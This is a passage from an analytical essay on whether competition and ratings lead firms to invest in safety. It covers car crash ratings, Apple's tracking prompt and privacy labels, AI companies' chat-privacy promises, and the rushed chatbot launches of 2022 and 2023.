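The 11% also includes the effect of advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote their awards. That makes it a poor measure of how many people look up ratings, but a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a door frame only needs to know what the award will do for sales. Suppose a model sells 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each. Selling 11% more would add $22 million a year in profit, which would pay for a good deal of engineering.

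Advertising may also explain why Duong and Scott found an effect and Pruitt and Hoffer did not. An award combines eight results into one badge that a dealer can mention to every customer, while a television report shows a crash once.

### How carmakers responded

When IIHS began testing in 1995, about half of the vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings. Virtually all have earned good ratings in that test since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Ratings in the small overlap test improved more quickly. About 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that almost every vehicle now earns a good one.

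Cars might have improved anyway as engineers learned more. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) looked for signs that the 1995 program made a difference. Carmakers knew about the tests in advance and substantially redesigned more models in 1995 than was usual before or afterward. Among models designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the test than older ones, but results improved steadily among later designs.

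The study then tested whether these improvements saved lives. It used records of US accidents from 1991 to 2011 in which at least one driver died. In many of them the other driver survived, so the study could estimate how much a car's design affected its driver's chances of surviving a severe crash. It adjusted for the cars' weight, airbags and seat belt use, and for drunk driving. Carmakers could have timed their redesigns to suit the tests, so the study used the year each model was due for a redesign on its normal schedule.

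Drivers' chances of survival closely followed the test results, with no improvement in cars designed before 1995 and steady improvement in later designs. The later designs reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by 10% over the period, about a fifth of the total fall. The study valued this protection at more than $500 per vehicle. *Do Automobile Crash Tests Save Lives?*, a poster by Nguyen that seems to come from the same project, left open how much the improvement adds to the cost of a car.

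By 1995, NHTSA had been publishing crash results for 16 years. Its test crashed the full width of a car's front, so carmakers could do well in it without preparing for crashes that hit only part of the front. This may be why newer designs did no better than older ones in the IIHS partial-overlap test until IIHS announced that test. The pattern suggests that carmakers mainly improve what a rating measures.

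IIHS (2026) made a much larger claim for its program, estimating that vehicle improvements encouraged by its tests had saved nearly 50,000 lives since 1995. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* calculated how many people would have died if the proportion of good-rated vehicles on the road had stayed where it was when each test began. This probably overstates how many people would have died without the ratings, because carmakers would surely have strengthened some cars over three decades anyway. The figure is better understood as an estimate of the lives saved by stronger cars than by the ratings alone.

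The same caution applies to the program's value for money. Global NCAP's *IIHS crash testing saves 50,000 lives since launch* compares nearly $540 billion in savings to society with the $600 million that insurers paid the institute from 1999 to 2024, and calls this an almost 900-fold return. The comparison leaves out what carmakers spent redesigning their vehicles and what buyers paid for them.

A good rating does seem to mean better protection on the road. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared small overlap ratings with driver deaths in real frontal crashes. Cars.com's *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact* reports that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjustments for vehicle type, vehicle weight and who was driving. Some of that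 difference could still come from careful people choosing well-rated cars. Liu and colleagues warn that this problem affects much of the research on crash ratings, even studies that compare two cars in the same collision.

Carmakers also improved cars with poor ratings, although Jeep's dealers saw little sign of a penalty. The award may explain why they did, because a company whose car fails to win it misses out on the extra sales that Duong and Scott measured, even if its existing customers never hear about the failure. As more rivals earn good ratings, a poor one also becomes harder to hide from anyone who compares models.

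Once nearly every car has a good rating, the people inside the cars are safer, even though the rating no longer helps any company win customers from the others, as in the earlier example of two firms that both invest in safety.

### Whether a simple grade is better than an exact score

Two cars can have the same grade and offer quite different protection. IIHS measures continuous quantities, such as how far the side of a car is pushed toward the driver's seat, then converts them into one of four grades. NHTSA converts its measurements into stars, and most vehicles get four or five. The exact measurements are available in technical reports, but few buyers would know how to interpret them.

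Liu and colleagues simulated which cars US buyers would choose if they saw an exact safety score instead. They used crash-test measurements and records of deaths to estimate how likely a driver was to die in each model, and car sales from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how much those buyers value safety. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year.

This result assumes that carmakers would keep building the same cars, but a different rating could change what they build. If a safety score above 80 out of 100 earns a good grade, a company whose car scores 76 has a strong reason to gain a few more points. A company whose car scores 92 gets the same grade as one with 81, so it may spend less on safety in the next version. If buyers saw the exact score instead, the first company would have less to gain from those few points, and the second would lose customers if it cut back.

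A simple grade can make companies either more or less careful, depending on how close they are to the threshold and where the tester sets it. Most cars pass without effort if the threshold is too low, and some companies won't try if it is too high. Liu and colleagues concluded that carmakers would have to cut back a great deal to cancel out the benefit of exact scores, and that they probably wouldn't.

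A less certain assumption is that buyers would pay as much attention to an exact score as to a simple grade. Liu and colleagues cite other research suggesting that simplifying a rating can make people notice it, but they set this question aside. If buyers responded as little to an exact score as they did to the televised crashes, many of the predicted 1,850 lives would not be saved.

IIHS has dealt with the problem differently, by keeping its grades simple and making the tests harder. Under its 2015 requirements, a car could win a Top Safety Pick award with an acceptable result in the driver-side small overlap test and no system for preventing frontal crashes. By 2017 it needed a good result in that test and an advanced crash-prevention system. Each change gave carmakers that already met the old requirements something new to work on.

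### The passenger's side

The 2012 small overlap test hit the driver's side because cars always have a driver but often have no passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles to do better in the test, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS wanted to know whether the manufacturers had also protected the front passenger.

IIHS took seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) that had earned good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again. Three others would have been rated acceptable. Two would have been rated marginal, including a 2014 Subaru Forester, the model whose good rating had pleased Subaru's dealers. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. Its structure was pushed 13 inches farther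 into the passenger compartment than it had been on the driver's side, and its door came open.

Once engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the driver's and passenger's sides. The Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but still protected the driver better than the passenger. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side, a change that neither engineers nor buyers could find by looking.

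IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, and the protection they added there was real, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Seven vehicles are too few to show how common the problem was. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a family that bought a RAV4 for its good rating would reasonably have expected the rating to apply to both front seats.

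The older moderate overlap test had caused no such problem in the two vehicles that IIHS checked, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Testers abroad ran similar crashes on right-hand-drive cars, so a company that sold the same model around the world had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. A second tester that tests slightly differently can evidently get carmakers to fix weaknesses that the first one misses.

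IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017. For 2019 models, it required at least an acceptable result on that side for a Top Safety Pick award, according to Duong and Scott's list of requirements. Almost every vehicle it tests now earns good ratings on both sides. Carmakers could have protected passengers all along, and they did so widely once passenger-side results counted toward an award.

### Harm to people in other cars

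US crash ratings also leave out the people in the other car. The frontal test crashes a car into a fixed barrier, which produces forces like those in a collision with a car of the same weight. A heavy pickup truck and a small sedan can therefore both earn a good frontal rating, even though the sedan's driver would be in much more danger if the two collided. NHTSA warns buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

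In the Texas accident records that Duong and Scott studied, an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raised the risk of a death in the other car in a collision by about 31%. Earlier research on older cars had found an increase of 47%. The extra weight protects the heavier car's buyers, but the danger to everyone they might hit is an externality. If enough people buy heavier cars for protection, others need heavier cars to protect themselves.

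The National Academies recommended telling car buyers more about how much size and weight matter in a crash, which would have made the ratings more accurate. Duong and Scott estimated that if the Top Safety Pick award took weight into account, a car that was 1,000 pounds heavier could sell about 20% more because of its better rating. And if the average car on the road became 100 pounds heavier, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier than they otherwise would.

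Those 7 pounds would raise the average again, which would lead buyers to add another half a pound, and so on. If all cars on the road were eventually replaced, an initial increase of 100 pounds would become about

100/(1 − 0.07) = 107.5 pounds.

People replace their cars slowly, so new cars would remain heavier than the rest, and people in older, lighter cars would bear the extra danger. Duong and Scott estimate that the additional deaths would cost about $213 million a year.

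This race is hypothetical because the award doesn't count weight. The 7-pound estimate is also uncertain. The effect behind it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and the calculation depends on how much safer award-winning cars are, which Duong and Scott seem to overestimate. If the true safety benefit is smaller, weight would matter more by comparison in the new rating, and the race would be faster.

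Their broader point, that more accurate information can help a buyer and harm other people, doesn't depend on the exact number. Because the ratings leave out weight, they don't reward carmakers for protection that puts other people at greater risk. But they also don't reward carmakers for making cars less dangerous to others. A rating that did so probably wouldn't sell many cars, since the buyer would be paying for a stranger's safety.

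### Why the ratings worked

The most important reason is that buyers expect a highly rated car to protect them. The person who pays for a stronger car usually rides in it, often with their family. Enough marginal buyers seem to value their own safety to make an award profitable for the carmaker.

The testers also didn't depend on carmakers for money. NHTSA is a government agency, and insurers fund IIHS. Insurers save on claims when fewer people are hurt, so they have no reason to overrate a car that performs badly.

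Every car in a given IIHS test faces the same crash. In the small overlap test, the car hits a rigid, five-foot-high barrier at 40 miles an hour, and instruments record the damage and the forces on the dummy. A carmaker can run the same test before putting a model on sale. The National Academies noted that testers usually crashed only one vehicle per model, so nobody knew how much the results would vary if the test were repeated. Small differences between cars could have been due to chance, but a car whose door pillar tears off has clearly failed.

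Researchers could then compare the ratings with what happened in real crashes. Tens of thousands of people die in US traffic accidents every year, so there is a great deal of evidence about which cars protect people. If a test had rewarded features that didn't help in real crashes, researchers would eventually have found this in the death records. They would have no comparable record for checking a rating of AI models for rare catastrophes.

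Finally, the testers had time to correct their mistakes. It took about 18 years for virtually every new car to earn a good rating in the first IIHS test, and five years for IIHS to add a passenger-side rating to the small overlap test. Throughout that time, federal safety standards set a minimum for every new car, so buyers who ignored the ratings still had some protection.

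## Whether firms keep promises buyers cannot check: privacy marketing

Car buyers can rely on testers who crash the car and measure the damage, but outsiders cannot track what happens to a customer's personal data, because it is stored on computers that only the company and its partners can examine.

Privacy is therefore a credence good. Suppose a woman gives her address and date of birth to a shoe shop, a pharmacy and a dating app, and three years later someone opens a credit card in her name. One of the three may have sold her details or lost them to a hacker, or the thief may have found them elsewhere. She can't tell which company, if any, is to blame, so a company at fault doesn't lose her business. In Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers keep promises because customers would eventually discover a lie and leave, but customers often wouldn't discover a lie about privacy.

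### What shoppers paid for a privacy rating

People say they care about privacy but rarely read privacy policies. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether shoppers would pay for privacy if they could see which shops offered more of it. The researchers built a shopping search engine that displayed up to four green boxes beside each online shop, with more boxes for a better privacy policy, such as one that ruled out sharing personal information.

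The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, screened out those who saw little risk in shopping online, and collected complete results from 48. Each participant used their own credit card to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator from real but unfamiliar shops. They received $45 and kept whatever they didn't spend. The cheapest shop came first in the search results and had no rating. The best-rated shop charged about 75 cents more.

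A third of the participants saw boxes showing the privacy ratings, and a third saw no boxes. The rest saw the same boxes, but the researchers told them the boxes measured accessibility for people with impaired vision, which few shoppers consider. The table compares the first two groups. The shares come from INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), which announced the study's journal publication.

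| | Saw privacy ratings | Saw no boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid for batteries | $15.23 | $14.64 |
| Average price paid for the vibrator | $15.88 | $15.26 |
| Bought batteries from the best-rated shop | 47.4% | 5.6% |
| Bought the vibrator from the best-rated shop | 33.3% | 0% |

People who saw the privacy ratings paid about 4% more. Without the ratings, about 80% of purchases went to the cheapest shop. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so shoppers were responding to the privacy information and not just to green boxes.

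The sample was small and unusually worried about privacy. Tsai and colleagues acknowledged that the cheapest shop was also first on the list, so some people may have chosen it to finish quickly. A bigger problem for the argument that competition rewards privacy is that the ratings summarized each shop's privacy policy, and nobody checked whether the shops followed it. A shop that broke a strong promise would have earned the same extra 60 cents as one that kept it.

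### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple has marketed privacy on a much larger scale, with slogans such as "Privacy. That's iPhone." Restricting advertising data costs Apple less than it would cost many competitors. Apple often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but it generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. With it, Meta could learn that someone who saw an ad for shoes on Instagram later bought them in Nike's app. Before April 2021, apps could read the number unless the user had turned this off. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires each app to ask permission through a standard prompt. If the user refuses, or the app never asks, the app cannot read the number.

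Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect with data on billions of advertisements. The share of US advertising traffic on Apple devices that companies could track fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach a user they could track than one they could not. If an advertisement to an untrackable user brings in $1.00, the average fell from about $1.37 to $1.09. They estimated that app publishers lost 21% of what they earned from advertising to Apple users. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, which gave him both access to data and a commercial interest in the subject.

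Other estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. PPC Land gives 11% to 15% after the launch and an industry average of 38% in early 2026. AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement, reported 50% worldwide in 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from which users are counted. Kraft and colleagues included traffic from children, whom apps are not allowed to ask, and from adults who had blocked all tracking requests.

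The prompt hurt Apple's rivals. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief forecast that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year (Fortune, 2022). That was nearly 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue. Meta had campaigned against the prompt and had reason to stress the damage, but independent evidence also points to a large effect. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that people clicked 37% less often on the Meta advertisements that relied most on tracking. Online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less exposed shops, depending on the method. Smaller shops bore most of the loss. An earlier version of the paper reported that advertisers also moved some of their spending from Meta to Google.

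Meta and others had also predicted harm to apps themselves. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* by comparing Apple's app store with Google's. An earlier version of their work found that the number of apps on Apple's store dipped and then recovered, according to a summary in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). Few developers started charging for free apps. PPC Land reports that a four-year study found that the likelihood of an upfront price rose by 0.071 percentage points.

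Apple kept part of the promise it made with ATT because the phone itself withholds the identifier when a user refuses tracking. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of 1,759 British apps in which the share with access to the identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%. But many of those apps could still collect enough details to recognize a phone by its combination of settings, which is called fingerprinting. Apple's contract with developers bans this, but users can't easily check whether developers obey. Companies can also still track people across their own apps, which helps companies with many apps more than those with only one.

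### How the rules favored Apple

Apple used a different prompt for its own personalized advertising than for other companies' tracking. Apple's prompt described the benefits of agreeing and displayed that option more prominently, while the other asked about "tracking". Baviskar and colleagues showed one of the two prompts, with the name of a company chosen at random, to 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. Of those shown Apple's prompt, 25% said they would agree, compared with 13% of those shown the other. The users were answering a survey, not making choices on their own phones, and two of the researchers worked at Meta. Still, random assignment makes it likely that the wording and layout caused the difference.

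European competition authorities objected to this unequal treatment. In *Targeted advertising*, France's Autorité de la concurrence announced in March 2025 that it had fined Apple €150 million. It accepted ATT's aim but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy French privacy law, so publishers had to show a second one, and users had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to block it. Apple didn't ask for consent in its own apps at all until the next version of its operating system, and the French data protection authority fined it separately for this. That authority also said that small changes to ATT could remove the double request without weakening users' protection.

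The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple about €98.6 million in December for the same double request. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority closed its own case without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Apple agreed to remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol, make its two prompts more alike, and let publishers combine the two requests. A trustee will monitor compliance for seven years, PPC Land reports. The decision covers users in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple maintained that its existing prompt was clear and pointed out that German data protection authorities agreed.

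Apple can partly defend treating itself differently because its advertising doesn't combine data from different companies. But it has far more data of its own than a small publisher does, and it asked users for that data in friendlier terms. App Tracking Transparency gave users real protection against tracking by other companies, but it is weaker evidence that Apple would give up much of its own revenue for privacy.

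### Labels that nobody checks

In December 2020, a few months before ATT, Apple began requiring developers to fill in an app store label that lists what data their app collects and why. Apple left enforcement almost entirely to developers and states that it doesn't verify their answers.

*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 1.6 million apps and found that only 70.1% had privacy labels nearly two years after Apple introduced them. Developers hardly ever changed a label once they had written it, and when they did, the new label usually listed more data collection.

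*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared iPhone apps' privacy labels with the apps' behavior. The researchers' software ran each app automatically, recorded the data it sent over the internet, and inferred the likely purpose. Of the 5,102 apps they tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had inaccurate labels. Most of these labels left out some data, often a device ID, user ID or location. The researchers chose some of the apps because their labels contradicted their privacy policies, so the share across the whole App Store may well be lower.

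The problem has persisted. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a device, described in *AVP-Inspect*, that operates Apple's Vision Pro headset, and ran 324 of its apps for 20 minutes each. Of these, 188 (58%) sent data that the developers had not properly disclosed in at least one of their privacy documents. The headset can collect data on hand and eye movements, so an inaccurate label can conceal more than it could on a phone. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available for both iPhones and Android phones. Developers had reported different practices for the two versions of 60% of the apps, although some versions may really behave differently.

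Many of these errors are probably unintentional. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, which may send data without the developers' knowledge. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides from suppliers of such code on how to complete the label, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide had no instruction to declare this.

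Developers also have a commercial reason not to check too closely what data their apps collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites evidence that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data collection. An honest developer therefore loses users that a rival can keep by leaving the same information out. Grossman's argument that silence exposes bad sellers assumes that sellers can't lie, but developers can lie on a label that nobody checks.

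Apple has since added an App Privacy Report to the iPhone, which lets users see what data each app has accessed and which websites it has contacted. But users have to find the report in the phone's settings and interpret it, and participants in focus groups for *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) got only limited help from it. Researchers with special software have done most of the checking.

### Whether competition protects privacy

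If rivalry rewards privacy, companies with many competitors should collect less data. Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2019), in *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, examined this with two years of data on more than 1.5 million Android apps. They identified each app's competitors from the similar apps that Google's store suggests, and estimated market shares from installations and ratings. They measured data collection by counting requests for 25 sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts (ZEW, *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*).

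Kesler and colleagues found that apps collected more data in markets with fewer strong competitors, and that apps with larger market shares collected more. The pattern also held when they used changes in competition that individual apps were unlikely to have caused. But popular apps may need more permissions because they do more, and a permission shows only what an app can read. Other research has found that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones, so the effect of firm size is less settled than the effect Kesler and colleagues found for apps. Users can look up permissions, so permissions are a better basis for competition than promises about what happens to data later.

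*Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) models why competition might have this effect and when it wouldn't. Firms in the model can earn money by charging customers and by selling information about them. Customers choose a firm and decide how much to tell it. Firms usually earn the most by concentrating on one source of income. Suppose a firm can sell a customer's data for $3. If the customer would pay $8 to keep the data private, the firm earns more by charging for privacy. If the customer would pay only $1, it earns more by offering a cheap service and selling the data.

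In the model, competition leads firms to disclose less customer data, but more intense competition doesn't necessarily improve privacy further if customers aren't willing to pay much for it. The shoppers in Pittsburgh paid about 4% more for privacy, which might support a modest market for private services. That market depends on customers knowing which firms sell their data, because otherwise a firm can charge for privacy and still sell the data.

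Facebook is the best-known case of a company accused of weakening its privacy promises after defeating its rivals. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2019) argued that the company had used privacy to win users while it still had to compete with services such as MySpace. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites, and retreated after protests. It later said it would not use the "Like" buttons on other websites to track people for advertising. In 2014, with most of its early rivals gone or fading, it began using data on web activity to target advertisements. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*, Srinivasan wrote that this was what Facebook "had spent seven years promising it did not and would not do". She regards the extra surveillance as a kind of monopoly price, which users pay in data instead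 of money.

The order of events fits her argument but doesn't prove it. Facebook had also gone public in 2012 and was under pressure to increase its advertising income. It competed for that income with Google, which tracked people too. Competition for advertisers can push a company to collect more data even while competition for users pushes it to collect less.

In its antitrust case against Facebook, now Meta, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the company offered worse privacy than it would have in a competitive market. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta, which by then competed with TikTok and YouTube, because the FTC had not shown that the company currently held a monopoly. The ruling didn't decide whether Facebook had been a monopoly in 2014, so it doesn't settle whether Srinivasan's account of that period is right.

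### What AI companies promise about chats

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and developers can use those conversations to improve their models or sell advertising. Anthropic generally didn't train its models on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it announced that it would do so unless users declined. It asked existing users to choose, with the permission already switched on. If they agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Rivals such as OpenAI already trained on consumer chats by default, so Anthropic gave up one way in which it had differed from them. It is unclear how much competition influenced the decision, though Anthropic said the data would help it build better models.

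The change didn't apply to business customers, whose contracts usually rule out such training. A large company can have lawyers negotiate over its data and can sue if the provider breaks the contract, while an individual subscriber mostly has a switch in the settings. Apple's experience with tracking suggests that the switch's default setting can matter a great deal.

A company may also be unable to keep a promise it means to keep. OpenAI told users it would delete erased chats within 30 days. In May 2025, a US court ordered it to preserve them as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI opposed the order and told its users about it, but for several months it kept chats it had promised to delete.

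Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the content and advertisements they see, except in some regions such as the EU. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users who paid little or nothing. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations. Weeks later, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising and bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had said it wouldn't place advertisements that way.

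Some companies have tried to make privacy technically verifiable. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a record of the software that its servers run, and outside researchers can inspect that software. The phone sends a request only after checking cryptographic proof that the server is running a version on the public record. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering and to prevent its own staff from reading it. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

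The table compares how far outsiders can check these promises.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doesn't train on the chats of consumers who decline | The setting and its default | Which chats the company uses in training |
| OpenAI deletes erased chats within 30 days | Whether a chat disappears from the user's account | Whether copies remain on its servers |
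| OpenAI keeps advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers and chats | Whether it labels advertisements, and any large bias in answers | Subtle bias, and who sees data inside the company |
| Anthropic shows no advertising in Claude | Whether advertisements appear | Hidden sponsorship of answers |
| Apple can't read requests to its private servers | The published software, and the proof that a server runs it | Undiscovered flaws in the software or hardware |

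Anthropic chose to compete on its promise to keep advertisements out of Claude, which is the promise ordinary users can check most easily. Anyone who sees an advertisement in Claude will know the company has broken it. A promise about training data would make a weaker commercial, because viewers would have to take it on trust.

Technical proof can verify more of a firm's privacy promises than a visible absence of advertising can, but most users must still rely on experts to examine the software. It also worsens the conflict between customers' privacy and monitoring for misuse, because automatic checks can run inside the protected system but staff can't easily investigate what they find.

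### When promises held

Where neither users nor researchers can check a promise, the law can still make breaking it expensive. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and agreed not to do so again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle FTC charges that it had violated the 2012 settlement. But the penalty came only after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and most privacy violations never attract such attention. The FTC can also act against AI firms that deceive customers, and it has opened inquiries into some of them.

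The promise behind Apple's prompt was the best kept of those made to phone users. The phone could withhold the identifier, so a refusal took effect whether or not a developer wanted to respect it. Apple also had little advertising income at stake in other companies' apps. Apple introduced the labels at nearly the same time, for many of the same apps, but relied on developers to report on themselves, and researchers were still finding widespread errors almost six years later. The difference supports the conditional view, since developers were much more reliable when the phone controlled their access to data than when they only had to describe what they did with it.

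Competition alone did little to correct the labels. An app developer could have gained by exposing a rival's false label, but would have needed software like that of Xiao and colleagues to find it, and customers would have needed a reason to believe a competitor. An AI company's promise not to train on private chats is similarly hard to check. Customers can hold the company to it only if the company lets an auditor inspect its training data, builds a system that provides technical proof of compliance, or faces a regulator with the power to demand its records.

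## Whether being first outweighs being careful: the chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023

The chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023 are the best evidence on the value of a head start. In 2022 several companies were keeping chatbots from the public, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within four months Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had each released a chatbot.

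### The chatbots that companies held back

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which reprints a New York Times investigation. In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version of a newer chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released the full version when ChatGPT appeared.

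Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) explains that a single answer from a chatbot leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and that Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. Some employees thought managers mainly feared bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Google dominated search and had little to gain from releasing a chatbot, so its caution before ChatGPT is weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

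Meta released its chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people took an interest in it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject if a user asked about religion. It still made racist comments, and Meta defended it and left it online.

Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific work, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its text sounded plausible but was sometimes false, and Meta took the demonstration down on November 17, after three days of criticism (VentureBeat, 2023). ChatGPT also produced false statements, but the public forgave it. A Google employee quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that people saw OpenAI as newer and as having "fewer sins to pay for". If that is right, a start-up could release a faulty product with less damage to its reputation than a large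 company would suffer.

### Two weeks to build ChatGPT

According to a June 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah, OpenAI had considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, its staff heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told them to get one ready as quickly as possible, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later. The report relies on four unnamed people recalling events more than three years earlier, but it gives a specific date for the original plan. If they remember correctly, a rumor about a competitor brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

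That is good evidence of a rushed schedule, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any particular safety test. ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI's business customers already had, so the company may have thought ChatGPT needed little new testing. According to Fortune (2023), Altman warned in December that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that nobody should rely on it for anything important.

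OpenAI's directors didn't get the chance to ask about testing before ChatGPT launched. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on the board, later said that they "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI had a nonprofit board partly to keep commercial pressure from deciding such questions, but the board couldn't do that for a launch it didn't know about.

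### What Google changed

ChatGPT attracted more than a million users in five days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately. The New York Times article *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's entire agenda changed within nine days. Pichai's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution. In a recording, Jen Gennai, who ran the team responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, described Walker's message to them as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Google also proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its risk reviews.

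The best-documented change is to Google's own launch standards. Google scored products on several qualities before release. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai, the head of the review team, told her team in December that a score of "80, 85 percent" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which carries a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, reports her remarks. They show that she was willing to accept a lower fairness score, but not what score Google's new chatbot, Bard, received.

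Google knew a good deal about Bard's faults before releasing it. Employees who tested it found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and some of its answers about scuba diving could have been fatal. In February, one called Bard "worse than useless" and wrote "please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Gennai's team had also warned that chatbots could spread false information, enable mass harassment and hurt users who became emotionally attached to them.

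In March 2023, two of the team's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to their list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch. Google released Bard to some users on March 21.

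Google did keep some precautions. It limited who could use Bard at first, added guardrails and disclaimers, and called the product an experiment. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in January, but Google and its parent company were cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time, so those losses are weak evidence of Google's priorities.

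At Meta, by contrast, there is evidence of pressure to move faster but not of any particular cut. Employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Meta's head of fundamental AI research, Joelle Pineau, answered that reviews should be efficient but that the priority was to make the right decisions.

### What a wrong answer cost Alphabet

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, before the public could use it. A promotional video showed Bard giving a wrong answer about which telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. On February 8, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, RTÉ reported.

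Investors had two reasons to sell besides the mistake. A Google event had failed to impress them, and they worried that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Nobody can tell how much of the $100 billion was a penalty for the mistake and how much was for being late, so it's unclear whether the loss gave Google more reason to test carefully or to hurry. Six weeks later Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections, so the fall in the share price evidently didn't persuade it to wait until they were satisfied.

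### Microsoft's bet on Bing

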